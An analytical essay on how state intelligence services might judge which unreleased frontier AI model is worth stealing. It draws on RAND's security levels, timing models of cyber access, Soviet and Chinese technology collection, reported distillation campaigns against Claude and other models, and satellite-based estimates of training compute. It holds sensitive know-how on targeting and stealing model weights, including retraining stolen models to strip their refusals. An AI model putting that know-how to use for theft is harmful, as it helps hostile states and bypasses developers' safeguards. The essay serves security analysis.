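# How foreign intelligence services could recognize the frontier AI model worth stealing

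## What stealing a model gives, and why a thief might have to choose

A frontier model is an AI model at or near the best capability of its time. A small number of companies train such models, and governments increasingly treat them as strategic assets because the same system that writes software for a bank can also look for weaknesses in an enemy's networks. A finished model is a very large file, and whoever copies the file has the model. RAND (2024), an American policy research organisation, counted at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its day leaked irreversibly through accident or indiscretion.

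A foreign intelligence service that wanted such a file would have to decide which one to take. Developers often have the best candidates for months before the public can use them, so the service would have to judge them from outside, on partial evidence. How hard that judgement is, and how much it matters, depends on what a stolen model is good for.

### What the thief gets, and what he still needs

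Weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained model. They are costly because they embody the data, methods and enormous amount of computation that went into training. RAND cited reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both 2023 models. By August 2025, AI Frontiers' *The Hidden AI Frontier* put the cost of a frontier training run at close to $1 billion.

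A thief avoids that cost. RAND names only two things he would still need. One is the model's architecture (its structure before training), which he might infer from the weights. The other is computing power for inference (running the finished model), which RAND estimated would cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens (pieces of words), or about 750 words.

That price makes the job look easier than it probably is. It covers a small piece of text from a GPT-4-generation model. To run thousands of copies at once, a state needs a great many advanced chips in one place, plus engineers and software that can spread a file of several terabytes across them and keep it running. A country under chip export controls may therefore get little work out of a stolen model. It could partly get around this by using the model to train smaller, cheaper ones, an approach that The Cipher Brief's *Helping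 the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models is a National Security Priority* calls "take and transfer".

Once the model is running, the thief can use it without the developer's monitoring or limits, and can train it further to remove its refusals or adapt it to their own tasks.

Stealing a model's weights differs from distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. Distillation copies some of the model's capability without access to its weights. *US Agencies Warn China Is Systematically Extracting Frontier AI Capabilities* (Townsend, 2026) reported that American agencies accuse Chinese companies of doing this systematically. But distillation requires querying the model, so most unreleased models are out of reach.

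*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) compares stealing a model's weights with stealing training methods. Stolen weights give the thief immediate capability with no further research, while a stolen method can be used to build successive generations of better models, but only by someone with the chips, data and engineers to use it. The paper's example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which made chatbots usable by training them on people's ratings of their answers. A spy who had obtained this technique before publication would have had no model to run, but his country could have used it to improve every model it trained afterwards.

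Methods also leak in small pieces, through a conversation or a glimpsed screen, so a service can collect them for years without risking much on any one piece. Weights are a single large object on guarded servers, so a thief has to choose which model to target mainly when stealing weights.

### From pretraining to release

The weights exist long before the public can try the model. The stages usually follow this order, though they overlap and developers sometimes skip one.

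| Stage | What happens | State of the weights | Who can test the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | The model learns to predict vast amounts of text | Unfinished copies, saved along the way | The developer's staff |
| Further training | The developer trains it to follow instructions, reason and use tools | Changing, increasingly capable | Staff, sometimes government or other invited evaluators |
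| Internal deployment | Staff use it for their own work, including AI research | Finished or nearly so | Staff and invited evaluators |
| Partner access | Selected customers or agencies use it | Finished, with later updates | Partners, usually under confidentiality |
| General release | Anyone can use it, usually for a fee | Finished, with later updates | Everybody |

An outsider has nothing to test during the first three stages, and during the fourth depends on what partners let slip. AI Frontiers gives an example from 2025, when OpenAI had a model that reached gold-medal level in the world's most prestigious mathematics competition but was not going to release it to the public for months. A developer also has a commercial reason to delay release, because selling access to a model that speeds up research gives competitors the same help.

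Opinion pieces in AI Frontiers and The Cipher Brief both argue that a country that wants to move from close follower to leader must steal internal models, because by the time a model is generally released, its developer is already working on a better one. Both pieces call for more government help with security, and neither cites a case of a state stealing an internal model. The reasoning holds up without one, at least for a thief who wants to lead. A thief who only wants a good hacking tool could settle for an older model.

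### The case for waiting

An intelligence service that has found a way to reach a developer's weights may expose that access by using it. The developer would then close the gap and watch more closely, so a patient state would save its access for one especially valuable model.

Axelrod and Iliev (2014), in *Timing of cyber conflict*, worked out when such patience pays, for any means of getting into a target's systems. Two probabilities describe the access. Stealth, *S*, is the chance that it still works in the next period if the attacker uses it now. Persistence, *P*, is the chance that it still works if he leaves it alone. The attacker sets a threshold and acts only when the stakes reach it. If *p* is the chance that they do so in a given year, *G* the average gain when they do, and *w* the worth today of a gain one year off (they take 0.9), the value of the access is

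$$V = \frac{pG}{(1 - wP) + pw(P - S)}$$

Waiting is worthwhile when stealth is low, persistence is high and a few rare occasions matter far more than the rest. Theft of a frontier model could plausibly meet all three conditions.

The formula also shows how much it is worth to recognize a prize. In one of the paper's examples, each year brings one of six equally likely prizes, worth 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 or 32. Assume also that using the access once destroys it (*S* = 0) and that unused access never decays (*P* = 1). The best policy is then to wait for the 32, which makes the access worth about 21. An attacker who cannot tell the prizes apart gains nothing by waiting and should strike at once, for an average of 10.5, so being able to recognize the prize roughly doubles the value of the access.

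If unused access has only a 50% chance of lasting each year, the thief should take any model worth 8 or more, and recognition raises the value only from 10.5 to about 12. A defender who keeps finding and closing old ways in therefore removes much of the benefit of being selective, but also gives the thief a reason to act sooner.

The patient strategy depends on the first assumption in Axelrod and Iliev's model, "You know the current stakes." That assumption is reasonable for a war or a diplomatic crisis but doubtful for an unreleased AI model, and the strategy fails if the service notices the special model only after rival models have caught up. Axelrod and Iliev also treat each year's stakes as independent of the previous year's, whereas AI models keep improving, so a better one is nearly always on the way and a thief could wait forever.

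*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025), a fictional forecast, includes this dilemma. In its mid-2026, Chinese intelligence believes it can steal the leading American company's weights, but perhaps only once, because the company will detect the theft and tighten security. The leadership wonders whether to steal the current model, Agent-1, or wait for a better one and risk being unable to steal it. It decides to wait. By early 2027 the company has Agent-2, which it keeps in-house. China's leaders recognize the model's importance and order the theft. Russia also tries to steal it but fails because it waited too long and invested too little in access.

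AI 2027 shows the logic clearly, but it isn't evidence that a foreign service could recognize the right model, because it assumes China already has spies who know which one to steal. They have been inside the company for years and belong to the small circle that knows what Agent-2 can do. A service without such sources would have to rely on chip purchases, hiring, published evaluations and gossip.

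Intelligence chiefs do at least follow individual models. *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning* (Martin, 2026) reports that in September 2026 the head of China's Ministry of State Security, Chen Yixin, named two American models, Claude Mythos and GPT-5.5-Cyber, as signs of a leap in cyber capability. Both names were already public, so Chen's mention of them shows attention rather than early recognition.

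### Four tests of a model worth stealing

Four tests cover most of what makes a model worth stealing to a state. A model that does well on one may be useless on another.

The model must do something the thief wants done, and do it well enough to make a difference. A record score in mathematics may mean little to a service that wants to break into telephone networks.

A stolen model's value depends on how much better it is than the best the thief can get otherwise, whether from his own country's developers, from open-weight models (those whose weights anyone can download) or by distillation. In written testimony to a committee of the US House of Representatives in April 2026, Yusuf Mahmood put China's frontier capabilities about seven months behind America's. In June, David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI adviser, put the gap at six to nine months, according to Axios' *China's AI advances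 collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026). The same article cites Stanford's AI Index, which suggests that Chinese models have largely erased the American advantage in quality.

Such estimates rely on models that outsiders can test, but a thief after an unreleased model needs to know the gap between that model and the best one at home, released or not. Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, told Axios that China may well have very good models in private. A Chinese service could find out about those, but it would still have to guess how good the unreleased American model is.

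A stolen model's **useful life** is the time between the thief's first use of it and the day the thief could have had equal capability without the theft. It shrinks as everyone else advances, but how much that matters depends on the thief's purpose, a distinction Sella Nevo, who led RAND's study of weight security, made in 80,000 Hours' *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models*. In competition between countries, it matters whether newer models have overtaken the stolen one. But if a model is capable enough for someone who wants to do "something terrible" with it, it remains so after newer models appear.

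Another test is whether the thief can run the model. A model may pass the other three tests and still be too demanding for the chips the thief can gather, or too slow on them to be useful. In *AI 2027*, China has about 12% of the world's AI computing power, and after the theft its leading company still struggles to get Agent-2 running efficiently.

Many who write about the subject would give the most weight to how much a model contributes to AI research. *AI 2027* measures its models this way. Stealing Agent-1 would raise China's research speed by nearly 50%, while Agent-2 triples the rate at which its developer improves its algorithms. AI Frontiers likewise expects automated research to make internal models far more valuable to thieves. This capability is attractive because months of faster research also improve the thief's later models, whereas a hacking tool loses its edge when defenders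 catch up.

There are good reasons to discount this view somewhat. Research also needs experiments, and experiments need chips, so a thief with a tenth of the developer's hardware cannot expect the same speed-up. Even in the scenario, a later model that does the work of 50,000 of the best programmers at thirty times human speed only quadruples the pace of progress, because of other bottlenecks. And a country without a serious AI programme of its own gains almost nothing from faster AI research. For a country with the programme and the chips, research value is probably still the first thing to consider, but it is hard to assess from outside because a developer measures it on its own staff and projects.

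### How well the weights are guarded

Whether a state has only one chance depends on the defences. RAND's 2024 study defines five security levels by the attackers each should stop. Level 1 should stop amateurs, and level 2 most professional hackers who make a moderate effort or pick targets at random. Level 3 should stop criminal syndicates, industrial spies and disgruntled employees. Level 4 is the first that should withstand most standard operations by leading state agencies, and level 5 is meant to withstand the few operations that the most capable states make their top priority.

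On 4 December 2026 the Financial Times reported that security assessments place OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below level 3. Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers* noted that the report cited two people familiar with the matter and that Reuters could not independently verify it. According to Khaleej Times' *China-linked hackers used AI to breach US agencies, NYT reports* (2026), Anthropic replied that RAND had made the assessments without access to Anthropic's systems, and that the company limits what it publishes about its controls to avoid helping attackers. Neither OpenAI nor RAND responded to Reuters.

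Anthropic's objection is fair, since a reviewer who cannot see the controls may rate them too high or too low. But the company had already conceded much of the criticism, and its admission is better evidence than the leaked rating. Gupta reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic systems vulnerable to Chinese and other government hackers* that Anthropic acknowledged in its August risk report that its protections were not sufficient against sophisticated insiders or state hackers using advanced methods. The company added that it believed no leading developer had reached the required level.

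Weak defences are one argument against the patient strategy, because a state that can get in repeatedly has less need to choose. But *AI 2027* also puts its fictional company at level 3, and the Chinese planners in the story still expect to succeed only once, because the company will react when it discovers the theft.

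## How states have chosen which foreign technology to steal

Historians know fairly well how some states chose which foreign technology to steal, and the best-documented cases are Soviet. The Soviet Union first used spies to follow work on the atomic bomb, and later ran a bureaucracy that took requests for Western technology from its weapons industry. China has since built a large system for reading what foreigners publish. For AI, the public evidence is recent and mostly concerns companies copying models that anyone can pay to use.

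### A physicist notices a silence

In early 1942 Georgy Flyorov, a young Soviet physicist serving as an air force lieutenant, went to the university library in Voronezh to look through American physics journals. Two years earlier he and Konstantin Petrzhak had discovered that uranium nuclei sometimes split spontaneously, and he wanted to see how foreign physicists had responded. He found no response. The journals had stopped carrying papers on nuclear fission, and the field's best-known physicists had stopped publishing. Flyorov concluded that the Americans were secretly working on a bomb, and in April he wrote to Stalin.

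He was right about the cause, because American physicists had agreed in 1940 to hold back their fission papers. His inference worked because fission had been one of the most active subjects in physics and so many people stopped publishing on it at once. It could still have been a false alarm, since the war had drawn many physicists into radar work, which would also have kept them from publishing on fission.

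No bomb existed in April 1942. The first chain reaction was eight months away and the first test more than three years away. Flyorov had detected an effort to build one, but he could not tell from the journals whether it would succeed, by what method or how soon.

In the autumn of 1941, the London station of Soviet intelligence had already obtained a British committee's secret finding that a uranium bomb was feasible, so it is unclear how much Flyorov's letter changed. In March 1943 Igor Kurchatov, the physicist in charge of the new Soviet project, reviewed what the agents had sent. He learned that the British preferred to separate uranium by gaseous diffusion, whereas Soviet physicists had favoured centrifuges. He also found hints that using plutonium might avoid the need to separate uranium. Kurchatov then asked the intelligence services to find out what the Americans had done on plutonium,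 and named laboratories where he thought the work was under way.

The person choosing these targets knew what he needed and could judge what came back. Later, Klaus Fuchs and Ted Hall, who both worked at Los Alamos, separately gave the Soviets the design of the plutonium bomb. Having two sources mattered because a design from only one might have been American disinformation. The Soviets copied the design for their first bomb, which they tested in 1949.

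Everybody knows which companies train frontier models, so a service interested in AI doesn't have to uncover a secret effort as Flyorov did. It has the harder problem of finding out whether one model is exceptional, and Flyorov's method is poor at that. Silence is also a weaker indicator (an observable fact that changes the probability that a model has a given capability) now that AI companies routinely keep their methods secret. The atomic case suggests that inside sources are more useful, but it also shows that the state needs someone like Kurchatov to evaluate what they provide. Without first-rate AI researchers to read its stolen documents, a service could still choose the wrong model.

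### The Soviet shopping list

By the 1970s the Soviet Union had made requests like Kurchatov's routine. The Military-Industrial Commission, or VPK, coordinated the weapons industry and decided which Western technology to collect for it. The West learned the details from Vladimir Vetrov, a KGB officer whom French intelligence codenamed Farewell. He handed over some 4,000 documents in 1981 and 1982.

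The US Office of the Secretary of Defense published an account of the system, *Soviet Acquisition of Militarily Significant Western Technology*, in September 1985. The report lists no authors, but Robert Gates, then the CIA's deputy director for intelligence, gave a broad hint about who wrote it. In *Letter to (Sanitized) from Robert M. Gates*, he told the recipient that "you may find the graphics and style familiar."

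The cycle began with requests from the ministries that built weapons. CIA's *Soviet Acquisitions of Western Technology and Projected Soviet Technological Needs* gives one motive as the need for technology that was critical to a programme but not readily available at home. The requests could be very specific. The CIA discusses, for example, the precision cinetheodolite, an instrument for tracking missiles in flight, which could have improved several Soviet test ranges and sped up flight testing.

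According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Moscow’s Technology Parasites*, the Technical Center inside the State Committee for Science and Technology served as a clearing house for the ministries' requests and the material that collectors brought in. Once the VPK approved the requests, they became "shopping lists" for the KGB and the other collecting agencies.

The state committee could also acquire technology legally, and had some scarce foreign currency for buying uncontrolled technology. CIA's *Soviet Acquisitions of Western Technology and Its National Security Implications* (1982) describes how the committee turned to the intelligence services when open or legal means failed. But the Soviets regarded all of this work as intelligence. A declassified American assessment published by the National Archives notes that they designated even the Academy of Sciences as an intelligence collector.

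Once the ministries received the technology, they had to report regularly to the VPK on their progress in building it into their weapons. The commission could therefore see which acquisitions had been useful, and each ministry had a reason to request technology it could use.

The New York Times' *U.S. Says Soviet Copies Some Arms* (1985) reported on the list when Washington released the paper. The figures usually quoted from Vetrov's documents are for 1980, when the VPK issued 3,617 collection tasks and the collectors completed 1,085 (30%) within the year.

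A 30% success rate was respectable for the VPK because it made thousands of requests, few of which mattered much individually. A state that saves its access for one special model depends on getting that one item, and if its chance is similar to the VPK's, it will probably get nothing. The comparison is rough because many Soviet requests were for hardware that had to be shipped across a border, while a model is a file.

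The VPK's other advantage, which would also help with AI, was that the technology's future users chose it. An AI laboratory knows what its chips can run, and a military hacking unit knows which tasks its current models fail at. But a ministry could only ask for something it knew or suspected existed. Soviet engineers could read about Western instruments in catalogues and journals, whereas nobody outside a developer can look up an unreleased model. The hacking unit could ask only for "a model that finds flaws in telephone networks", and the collectors would have to work out whether any company had one. Grading would also come late. Ministries took years to absorb new hardware, but developers replace their models within months, so a stolen model could be out of date before it was graded.

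A state that lists the technology it wants to steal also risks having the list used against it. Gus Weiss, a White House official who worked on the American response to Farewell, later wrote that the CIA used the Soviets' list to feed them doctored goods, including computer chips that ended up in military equipment and flawed turbines for a gas pipeline. This is a participant's account, and outsiders cannot check most of it. Even without his account, it is clear that a defender who knows exactly what a thief wants can prepare a false version, and that a thief who cannot test the original beforehand would struggle to notice.

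### China's system for reading foreign science

China put more weight on what foreigners publish. In a 2021 study for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, William Hannas and Huey-Meei Chang argued that China turns to open sources first for science and technology intelligence, whereas the United States uses them mostly to support secret reporting.

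The system dates from the 1950s. Its central body is the Institute of Scientific and Technical Information of China, which belongs to the science ministry. China built a network of specialized and regional institutes around it that employed tens of thousands of people by the mid-1980s. Their staff collect foreign papers, patents, standards and conference proceedings, and turn them into assessments of who leads a field and where China lags. National leaders, planners, the armed forces and companies use these assessments.

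Reading open sources also guides secret collection. In 1991 two Chinese specialists, Huo Zhongwen and Wang Zongxiao, published a manual on gathering defence science intelligence. They estimated that open sources could meet about 80% of the need, leaving the rest to other means. They also advised collectors that piecing together many small public details could reveal the outline of a secret.

Such a system suits AI, a field that still produces an enormous number of papers, benchmark results and job advertisements. It avoids the VPK's main weakness, because analysts who read widely can tell a ministry about things it had not thought to request. They can probably also narrow the search to a few companies and identify which capabilities those companies are working on. But this may not be enough to choose a model. Before an intelligence service uses its only access, it has to compare one unreleased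 model with the next, and the difference may appear only in test results that the developer does not share.

### Copying the models on sale

The best public evidence of what Chinese organizations want from American AI comes from distillation. Developers can count the questions distillers send and see which models and skills they target.

On 8 September 2026 the American agencies NSA, CISA and FBI published an advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns*. They accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of extracting billions of tokens from models including versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok, through millions of requests since at least late 2024. The agencies concluded that distillation had become the core of the companies' development strategy.

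The companies seem to have drawn on a wide range of models. According to the agencies, Moonshot's sources included Claude Fable 5, a recent and powerful model, but also GPT-3, which dates from 2020, and GPT-oss-20b, a small open-weight model that Moonshot could have downloaded. Z.AI concentrated on more capable models. Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* reports that by mid-2026 Z.AI had taken billions of tokens from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 to develop step-by-step reasoning.

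In the advisory, the agencies list GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. But DeepSeek released R1 in early 2025 and OpenAI did not release GPT-5 until August, so GPT-5 cannot have helped to train R1. This mistake makes the advisory's lists a poor guide to which model a firm wanted at a given moment, though it does not invalidate the main charge, which AI companies had already made separately.

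The agencies also judged only that the campaigns took place "likely with Chinese government awareness". In the standard vocabulary of American intelligence, "likely" means a probability of about 55 to 80%. Even if the government was aware of the campaigns, it may not have told the companies which models to copy.

China rejects the accusation. Its embassy in Washington called the American claims a "deliberate attack" on the country's AI industry, according to CNN, and foreign ministry spokeswoman Mao Ning said that China's progress reflected its own scientific strength. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened sanctions against companies whose distillation amounted to theft.

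Anthropic, which makes Claude, has published the most detailed figures. *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) describes campaigns by three companies, and *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes campaigns by seven.

| Company | Period | Exchanges with Claude |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Disclosed in February 2026 | Over 150,000 |
| Moonshot | Disclosed in February 2026 | Over 3.4 million |
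| MiniMax | Disclosed in February 2026 | Over 13 million |
| Alibaba | May to July 2026 | Over 151 million |
| Moonshot | May to July 2026 | Over 23 million |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July 2026 | Over 12.1 million |

The growth is probably real, though some of it may come from better detection. Anthropic also has a stake in this because it competes with these companies and cites their campaigns as a reason for export controls on chips. Other developers have made similar complaints. TechInformed's *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation* reports that OpenAI accused DeepSeek of "ongoing efforts to free-ride" in a February memo to a congressional committee. Alibaba did not immediately respond to a request for comment on the September findings, according to Internazionale's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026).

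The MiniMax case is the most directly relevant to how a company chooses. Anthropic detected the campaign while it was running, before MiniMax had released the model it was training. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours.

Switching within a day is weak evidence that MiniMax could recognize an exceptional model. That left little time for careful testing, so the company probably switched simply because a new model was out. It also risked almost nothing, because it could have switched back the next day, whereas a thief with only one chance could not undo a bad choice.

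The requests are better evidence of which skills the companies wanted. Alibaba targeted software engineering, long tasks that a model carries out on its own, and kernel development. Kernel development means writing the low-level code that makes chips run efficiently, which is clearly useful to a company short of advanced chips.

Anthropic also reported that all the campaigns it had disrupted since February targeted models on general release. It had seen no attempts on Mythos 5 or Mythos Preview, which the public cannot use. China's security minister had named Claude Mythos in public, so the Chinese state knew about it. Distillers may have left the Mythos models alone because they had no access to them, so we can't infer from the lack of attempts whether an intelligence service was interested.

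Even people who use a model directly may not know which one it is. Anthropic found that Moonshot had passed almost 300,000 of its own customers' requests to Claude over ten days and presented the answers as coming from its Kimi models. Anthropic judged that one of those customers was probably affiliated with the Chinese military. The customers had no reason to be suspicious, and an intelligence service deliberately testing a model would do better. But developers could also make it harder for distillers to know what they are getting. The American agencies recommend countermeasures that include subtly altering the answers given to suspected distillers and moving them to a weaker model without telling them. This is a mild version of what Weiss said the CIA did with the Soviet list.

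### Spies looking for AI research

Companies carry out most distillation. Google has published some of the better evidence on what state hackers look for, and its findings changed during 2026. In February, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) reported that in 2025 Google had seen no direct attacks on frontier models by the state-backed groups it follows. The attempts to copy its Gemini models came from private companies and researchers around the world.

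In June Google described UNC6508, a Chinese state-linked group that was collecting AI research among many other things. *Public and Private Medical Community Targeted by China-Nexus Threat Actor* (Whitsell, McGuiness and Umair, 2026) traces UNC6508's activity back to September 2023. The group's known victims were medical and academic research institutions in North America, including military health institutions.

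Investigators recovered the list of terms that the group used to pick out emails at one of its victims. Most of the terms concerned defence and technology, including AI, drones and American operations in the Indo-Pacific. The list also contained contact details for people working in these fields. Several words were misspelt, which suggested to the investigators that someone maintained the list by hand. The list included one disease, chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus that had caused an outbreak in Guangdong, China, from July 2025.

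This looks like a smaller, modern version of the VPK's list. The chikungunya entry suggests that domestic needs shaped the collection and that somebody updated the list when those needs changed. But the group searched by topic, which works when a collector can take everything that matches and let analysts sort it. A list of topics would not help much in choosing between two unreleased models from the same developer.

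Google reported in September that both spies and extortion gangs had increasingly targeted proprietary AI research and models in the second quarter of 2026, according to Infosecurity Magazine. The targets included AI companies and organizations that use AI in government, the armed forces and health care.

ITmedia's *サイバー攻撃者はAIを使うだけではない 企業のAI資産自体を狙い始めている* describes a break-in at a health-care organization in which the attackers stole its own AI models along with drug research, then demanded a ransom. They could extort money without knowing how good the models were, as long as the victim valued them.

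CrowdStrike, which sells security services, estimates that China-linked hackers carried out more than 58% of state-sponsored targeted intrusions against technology companies, according to eWeek's *CrowdStrike Report Flags China-Linked Espionage Risk to AI IP* (2026). CrowdStrike infers that an interest in AI capabilities is part of the reason, but technology companies hold many other things that a spy might want.

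No public case shows a state picking out an unreleased model. The distillers copied models that were already on sale, and UNC6508 took AI research from institutions that do not build frontier models. But such a case would probably not become public, because the developer might never notice the theft and would have commercial and security reasons to say little if it did. The state's targeting could also stay secret, just as the VPK sent out its lists for years before Vetrov gave them to the French.

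## What chip purchases and data centres show

Developers can't hide the data centres where they train a model, even if they keep the model itself secret for months. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* describes warehouses of specialized chips that use as much power as small cities. Much of what outsiders know about developers' hardware comes from Epoch AI, a research organisation that publishes data on the chips, money and methods behind AI.

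An intelligence service that can estimate the number of chips in a building can also estimate how large a training run the building could support. The size of a run is measured by its training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train the model. This estimate is probably the closest thing to a measurement that the service can get without a source inside the company. To judge how good the model is, the service also has to know what the chips were doing and how well the developer used them.

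### What is public about a developer's chips

Developers disclose some of the best figures themselves. OpenAI has published the electrical capacity of its rented data centres, which was 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) converts the last figure into about 1.7 million H100-equivalents, a common unit for comparing hardware that is based on an Nvidia chip. Epoch also uses testimony by OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, and an internal OpenAI memo that put Anthropic's capacity at 1.4 gigawatts.

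Companies that go public must reveal more. MiniMax and Z.AI, which American agencies later accused of distillation, disclosed their spending on research compute when they listed in Hong Kong in January 2026.

Chip sales give a broader picture, but a purchased chip may not be running yet. Epoch estimates that manufacturers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. If installation takes three months, about 16 million were running by then. If it takes six months, about 12 million were.

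Some local governments publish detailed records about individual data centres. Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains that data centres normally need air-quality permits because their backup diesel generators pollute. The permit gives the number and size of the generators, which companies often choose to match the site's peak power demand. Applications may also include blueprints and the number of planned buildings. These records are easiest to find in parts of the United States, and many other places put nothing online.

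Satellite images show what the builders have actually put up. Epoch's staff look at the cooling equipment, since nearly all the electricity that chips use turns into heat. From the specifications of hundreds of products, they worked out how cooling capacity depends on the type of unit, the number and diameter of its fans and the floor space it takes up. They then calculate

$$\text{IT power} = \frac{\text{capacity per cooling unit} \times \text{number of units}}{\text{cooling overhead}}$$

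IT power is the electricity that the computing equipment can use. The overhead allows for heat from lighting and power supplies. At one Google building in Nebraska, Epoch counted seven cooling towers with two fans each and estimated a cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts, which almost exactly matches the figure in a permit.

Epoch expects 80% of its estimates of IT power to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. Its cooling model's predictions were between 77% and 118% of the reference figures available for comparison. But Epoch had adjusted the model using the same figures, so it may be less accurate for unfamiliar buildings. At a Microsoft site in Wisconsin, Epoch's staff mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers and estimated 1.5 gigawatts. They caught the mistake because the figure was absurd for a building of that size, but they could easily have missed a smaller error of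 the same kind.

Epoch's database also misses many sites. On 3 December 2026, Epoch estimated that it covered 46% of the world's working AI compute, with a 90% interval of 30% to 79%. A state with its own satellites could probably do better, and even companies can buy this kind of analysis. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* notes that the research firm SemiAnalysis sells a data-centre model that also relies on satellite images.

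### From power to training compute

Suppose an analyst estimates a data centre's IT power at 145 megawatts. A server with eight H100s draws about 10 kilowatts, and Epoch adds 14% for other computing equipment, so the site could run about 100,000 H100s. If the power estimate could be off by up to a factor of 1.4 in either direction, the range is about 70,000 to 140,000 H100s.

The analyst also needs to know which chips the site contains. Epoch AI usually infers this from what the company was buying a few months before the site opened. A wrong guess can matter more than an error in the power estimate, because newer chips do much more work for the same electricity. Its *Google Omaha* projects that one site's IT power will rise by two-thirds by 2028, from 237 to 395 megawatts, while its compute rises about 4.5-fold, from 199,000 to 904,000 H100-equivalents.

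With a number of chips in hand, the rest is multiplication:

$$\text{training compute} = \text{chips} \times \text{peak speed} \times \text{utilization} \times \text{time}$$

Peak speed is the most operations a chip can perform per second. Utilization is the share of that speed a training run achieves, which is well below 100% because chips spend time waiting for data and for one another. For 100,000 H100s with a peak of 9.89 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second, 40% utilization and 90 days (7.78 million seconds), the result is

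$$10^5 \times 9.89\times10^{14} \times 0.40 \times 7.78\times10^{6} \approx 3.1\times10^{26}\ \text{FLOP}$$

For comparison, Epoch AI put the training compute of GPT-4o, OpenAI's main model of 2024, at between 1 × 10²⁵ and 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The imaginary run is at least six times larger.

An outsider would rarely know the utilization or the length of the training run. If utilization is 30% to 50% and the run lasts 60 to 120 days, the estimate of training compute ranges from about 1.5 × 10²⁶ to 5.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP. If the number of chips is also uncertain by a factor of 1.4, the range widens to between 1.1 × 10²⁶ and 7.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, although the estimate would reach either end only if all three errors were in the same direction.

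The peak speed is somewhat uncertain. The figure of 9.89 × 10¹⁴ is for 16-bit arithmetic, but Epoch believes that most frontier training now uses less precise 8-bit numbers. An H100's theoretical peak speed is twice as high with 8-bit numbers.

Utilization also depends on the kind of training. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) assumes 15% to 35% for the pretraining of Chinese models on H800s, a version of the H100 with slower connections. It assumes much lower utilization for reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and learns from the results, giving 5% to 20% in the main text and 1% to 10% in the appendix. The discrepancy suggests that people outside the companies know little about the true figure. As developers do more reinforcement learning, an analyst who assumes 40% throughout will overestimate the compute behind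 a model.

Epoch has applied this kind of reasoning to OpenAI's GPT-4.5. It estimated, partly from satellite images of a Microsoft site in Arizona, that OpenAI had used 40,000 to 100,000 H100s for 90 to 165 days. At 40% utilization, the formula gives 1.2 × 10²⁶ to 5.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP, nearly a fivefold range. OpenAI had already released GPT-4.5 when Epoch made this estimate. A service assessing an unreleased model would have to do the same work without knowing that the model existed.

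### What else the chips could be doing

The formula assumes that all the chips are training one model, but developers also use their chips to answer customers' questions, run experiments and generate training data.

Epoch estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on compute for research and development in 2024, and nearly $2 billion on inference. Only about $500 million of the research money paid for the final training runs of models that OpenAI released, such as GPT-4.5. These runs accounted for about 7% of the company's total compute spending. The underlying figures came from documents OpenAI showed investors in September 2024, so they include projections for the last months of the year. Epoch also had to guess how OpenAI spread some research costs over several years.

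Denain and Wu estimated that final runs took 9.6% of research compute spending at OpenAI and similar shares at two much smaller companies, 12.3% at Z.AI and 22.6% at MiniMax. Final runs probably account for a somewhat larger share of the actual computation, because experiments usually leave chips idle more often.

If 100,000 H100s ran for a year at 40% utilization, they would perform about 1.2 × 10²⁷ operations. If a tenth of that went into final training runs, those runs would total 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations, and several models might share them. An analyst who assumed that all the chips' work went into one model would then overestimate that model's training compute at least tenfold.

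Denain and Wu's spending categories also make an unreleased model harder to find, because exploration includes models that a company trains but never releases, along with small tests and synthetic data. The company's accounts would look much the same whether it had spent the money on an exceptional model for its own staff or on months of failed experiments.

Even the user of a data centre may be hard to identify. OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of their chips, and Epoch notes that the arrangements for particular sites are often secret. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, a data centre in Memphis that xAI had built for its own models. Before the deal became public, an analyst watching the building would have attributed its roughly 300,000 H100-equivalents to xAI instead of Anthropic.

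Google and Meta own their chips but divide them between frontier models and other work, such as choosing what people see on Instagram. Epoch estimates that the five developers with the most compute together probably used less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. A huge new AI data centre is therefore weak evidence that someone is about to train a frontier model there.

### Telling training from serving

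An outsider would benefit from knowing whether a data centre was training a model or serving customers, and the two draw power differently. When thousands of chips train a model together, they all compute, then all exchange results, so the power they draw rises and falls with each cycle. CIGRE (2025), an international association of power-grid engineers, describes the load from training as highly variable and the load from serving as less so.

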